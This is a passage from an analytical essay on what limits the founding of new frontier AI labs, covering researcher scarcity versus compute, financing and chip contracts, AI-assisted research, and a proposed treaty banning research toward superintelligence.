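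The survey is a weak guide to new frontier labs. It ran in June and July 2022 (CSET, *Compute Survey 2022*), before the release of ChatGPT and the rise in spending that followed. It also asked about individual projects. A professor who needs eight chips and a good doctoral student may well find the student harder to get, but the same may not be true of a lab that needs 100,000 chips and the staff to use them. Still, the result suggests that hiring limits can slow ordinary AI research even where computing power is adequate.

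### Whether computing power can replace researchers

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a lab that loses researchers can largely make up for it with more chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra chips help less and less unless the lab also has enough people to use them. In one common formula, research output *Y* depends on labour *L* and computing power *K*:

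*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input and then loses half its researchers. If σ is 2, output falls by 27 per cent, and the lab can restore it by adding 67 per cent more computing power. If σ is 0.5, output falls slightly more, by 33 per cent, but no finite amount of computing power can fully restore it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Researchers and computing power were substitutes in the baseline version of their model, but complements in a version that accounted for the growth of the best AI models, which meant that a test at close to full size used more computing power each year.

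This disagreement affects how much limits on movement would matter. If people and computing power are substitutes, a well-funded new lab could make do with fewer experienced people, and a rule that kept some of them away would do little. If they are complements, a state could stop a new lab by denying it either one, even if it had plenty of the other. The version with complements seems more realistic for frontier labs, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so someone has to test it at scale. But Whitfill and Wu had data on only four companies, and they measured how existing labs do research, not what it takes to found one.

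### Who can get the chips and the money

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing power. But Anthropic already had billions of dollars in revenue and could raise money in ways that a new company cannot. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes a $35 billion deal in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs most of the debt. Lenders would probably not accept such terms for a team of ten people without a product.

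New labs attract large first rounds, but these are small compared with what the leading labs spend. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, the $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop raised would last about 11 days. Anthropic's spending has also been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, and a new lab took two years to reach Anthropic's current level, Anthropic would by then be spending 16 times as much as the new lab.

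The final training run is only a small part of this cost. Epoch AI found that at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, most of the computing power for research went to other work, such as experiments. Experienced researchers can skip some of those experiments, so they are worth more to a lab with few chips. But hiring them can only partly make up for having few chips, because some methods improve large models more than small ones, and the labs with the most chips can also hire the best researchers.

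At least outside China, chips are available to anyone who can pay enough. Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a rich newcomer could outbid other users. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows how quickly an established lab can buy more capacity, and at what cost. American export controls are a separate obstacle for Chinese labs, which may have the money but still be unable to buy or rent the best chips.

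Long contracts may make it harder for newcomers to get capacity. By November Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and much of it running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Suppliers can use such contracts to finance new data centres, so the contracts don't only take existing chips away from others. Some of the capacity could also return to the market, because from early 2027 either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their deal, Anthropic's largest for Nvidia chips, on 90 days' notice.

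Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, while also building rival models. A new lab that relies on one of them for both money and chips may therefore lose both at once. This violates the entry model's assumption that funding and access to chips are independent. Founding teams aren't independent of funding and chips either, because investors choose labs largely for their people, and experienced researchers are more willing to leave a job if they expect to have chips.

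Which input is scarcest also depends on how close to the frontier a lab has to be. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research in the first half of 2025, about a tenth of Anthropic's rate that year. In October 2026 its GLM-5.3 model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a lab that far behind counts as a frontier lab, many investors could afford to start one, and the supply of experienced teams may limit the number of labs more than money does. If a lab has to match the best models, few investors could afford one, and blocking a team would often not change the number of labs because no one would have funded that team's lab.

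### If AI does more of the research

Automated research could make founding teams less scarce, because a small team with good AI tools might do work that once needed a much larger one. The labs' own figures show heavy use of such tools. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The company also valued its staff's use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. That value overtook monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April, and rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

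These figures measure use more than results. A list price differs from both Anthropic's cost of running the model and the value of the work, and more code does not necessarily mean better research. Anthropic also published the figures while it was trying to sell shares, so it had reason to stress its productivity. Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month has the same limit, since it also values use at list prices.

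Anthropic's hiring is also evidence against the idea that AI tools simply replace staff. Its headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while Claude took over most of the coding. With these tools, the company may have grown faster and needed fewer people than it otherwise would have, but it still competed for staff.

One reason may be that people still have to do some of the tasks. If AI could do 80 per cent of a project's work instantly, the project would go only five times as fast, because the human part would still take a fifth of the original time. If AI could do 90 per cent, the limit would be ten times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of progress. More efficient AI does more research with the same computing power, but only more capable AI raises the limit in this example, by reducing the share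 of tasks that only people can do.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes other possible bottlenecks, such as computing power for experiments and for training. If AI agents produce ideas ten times as fast but a lab can't test ideas any faster, most of the extra ideas will wait. Automation would then shift the shortage from people to chips, and limits on researchers' movement would affect the number of labs less.

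AI models could both help and hinder new labs. With their help, five people might be able to do what Anthropic's founders needed dozens of colleagues to do, so more groups could found a lab. These groups would also depend less on any one specialist whom a visa rule or a non-compete clause kept away. But they would have to buy the models from the labs they wanted to compete with, which could use their best models internally before selling them. Outsiders can also lose access overnight, as the June 2026 order showed.

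Incumbents may also pay less for the same help. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so work that costs an outside team a dollar might cost Anthropic about 15 cents to run, on average. The real gap is smaller when chips are short, because Anthropic then gives up sales by using the chips itself.

Incumbents probably gain more from using AI in research at present, since they have better models, lower costs and more chips for experiments. Anthropic's plan rests on this advantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use each model to build the next, and as an admission that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. If it works, new labs will find it harder to catch up, even if researchers can move freely. But if good open models stay only a few months behind,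 small teams will have tools nearly as strong without relying on a competitor.

Automation may also make a few departures more important. Someone who can direct thousands of AI agents and judge their results would be harder to replace than an engineer who writes code. A state that wanted to prevent a new lab might then need to stop only two or three people from leaving, but it would have to know who they were.

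### A treaty that would ban some research

Limits on movement restrict where researchers can work, but a treaty proposed in November 2025 would stop some of the work itself. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, drafted it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers could proceed without catastrophic risks such as human extinction. People could still use today's safe applications.

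The draft would bar researchers from work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, lists frontier AI research, work on general-purpose capabilities and possibly AI chip design as examples, but does not settle exactly where the boundary should be. Work on training models with less computing power would probably be barred, but work on detecting tumours in scans would probably be allowed unless it also improved general-purpose models.

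The treaty would rely on national laws against such research and on several kinds of checks, because its members would not trust one another. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre because testing a new idea may take only a few people and a modest number of chips. Inspectors would therefore have to look at people and organisations as well as equipment. They could interview known researchers, protect staff who reported violations and examine what a lab's computers had been running. They would also have reason to question a specialist who suddenly stopped publishing or moved to a company with no obvious use for her skills.

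The draft treaty pairs the research ban with limits on the scale of training and controls on chips, because neither the ban nor these restrictions would work for long alone. Suppose a dangerous model needed 27 times as much computing power as the treaty allowed, and researchers cut the amount needed to a third every year. After three years, someone could train the model within the limit. The numbers are invented and real progress is less regular. A research ban would slow this progress, but without controls on chips, a lab could still build a more capable model by using known methods at a larger scale.

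The main objection is that a state could cheat on research more easily than on chips. A dozen people in a government office would be much harder to find than a large data centre, and more effective checks would intrude further on ordinary scientific work. MIRI's team can reply that a secret group would still need chips to turn its ideas into a powerful model, so it would have to evade both sets of controls. That reply is strongest while frontier training needs huge data centres, and it weakens with each improvement the ban fails to stop. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

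Such a treaty would affect founding teams differently from a visa rule, because a researcher who moved from San Francisco to Beijing would face the same ban on training more powerful models. Countries outside the coalition would become the obvious destinations, so the coalition would have to persuade them to join or keep them from getting enough chips. Existing companies inside the coalition could keep selling their current models, so the treaty might leave the number of AI companies almost unchanged while stopping all of them from advancing the frontier.
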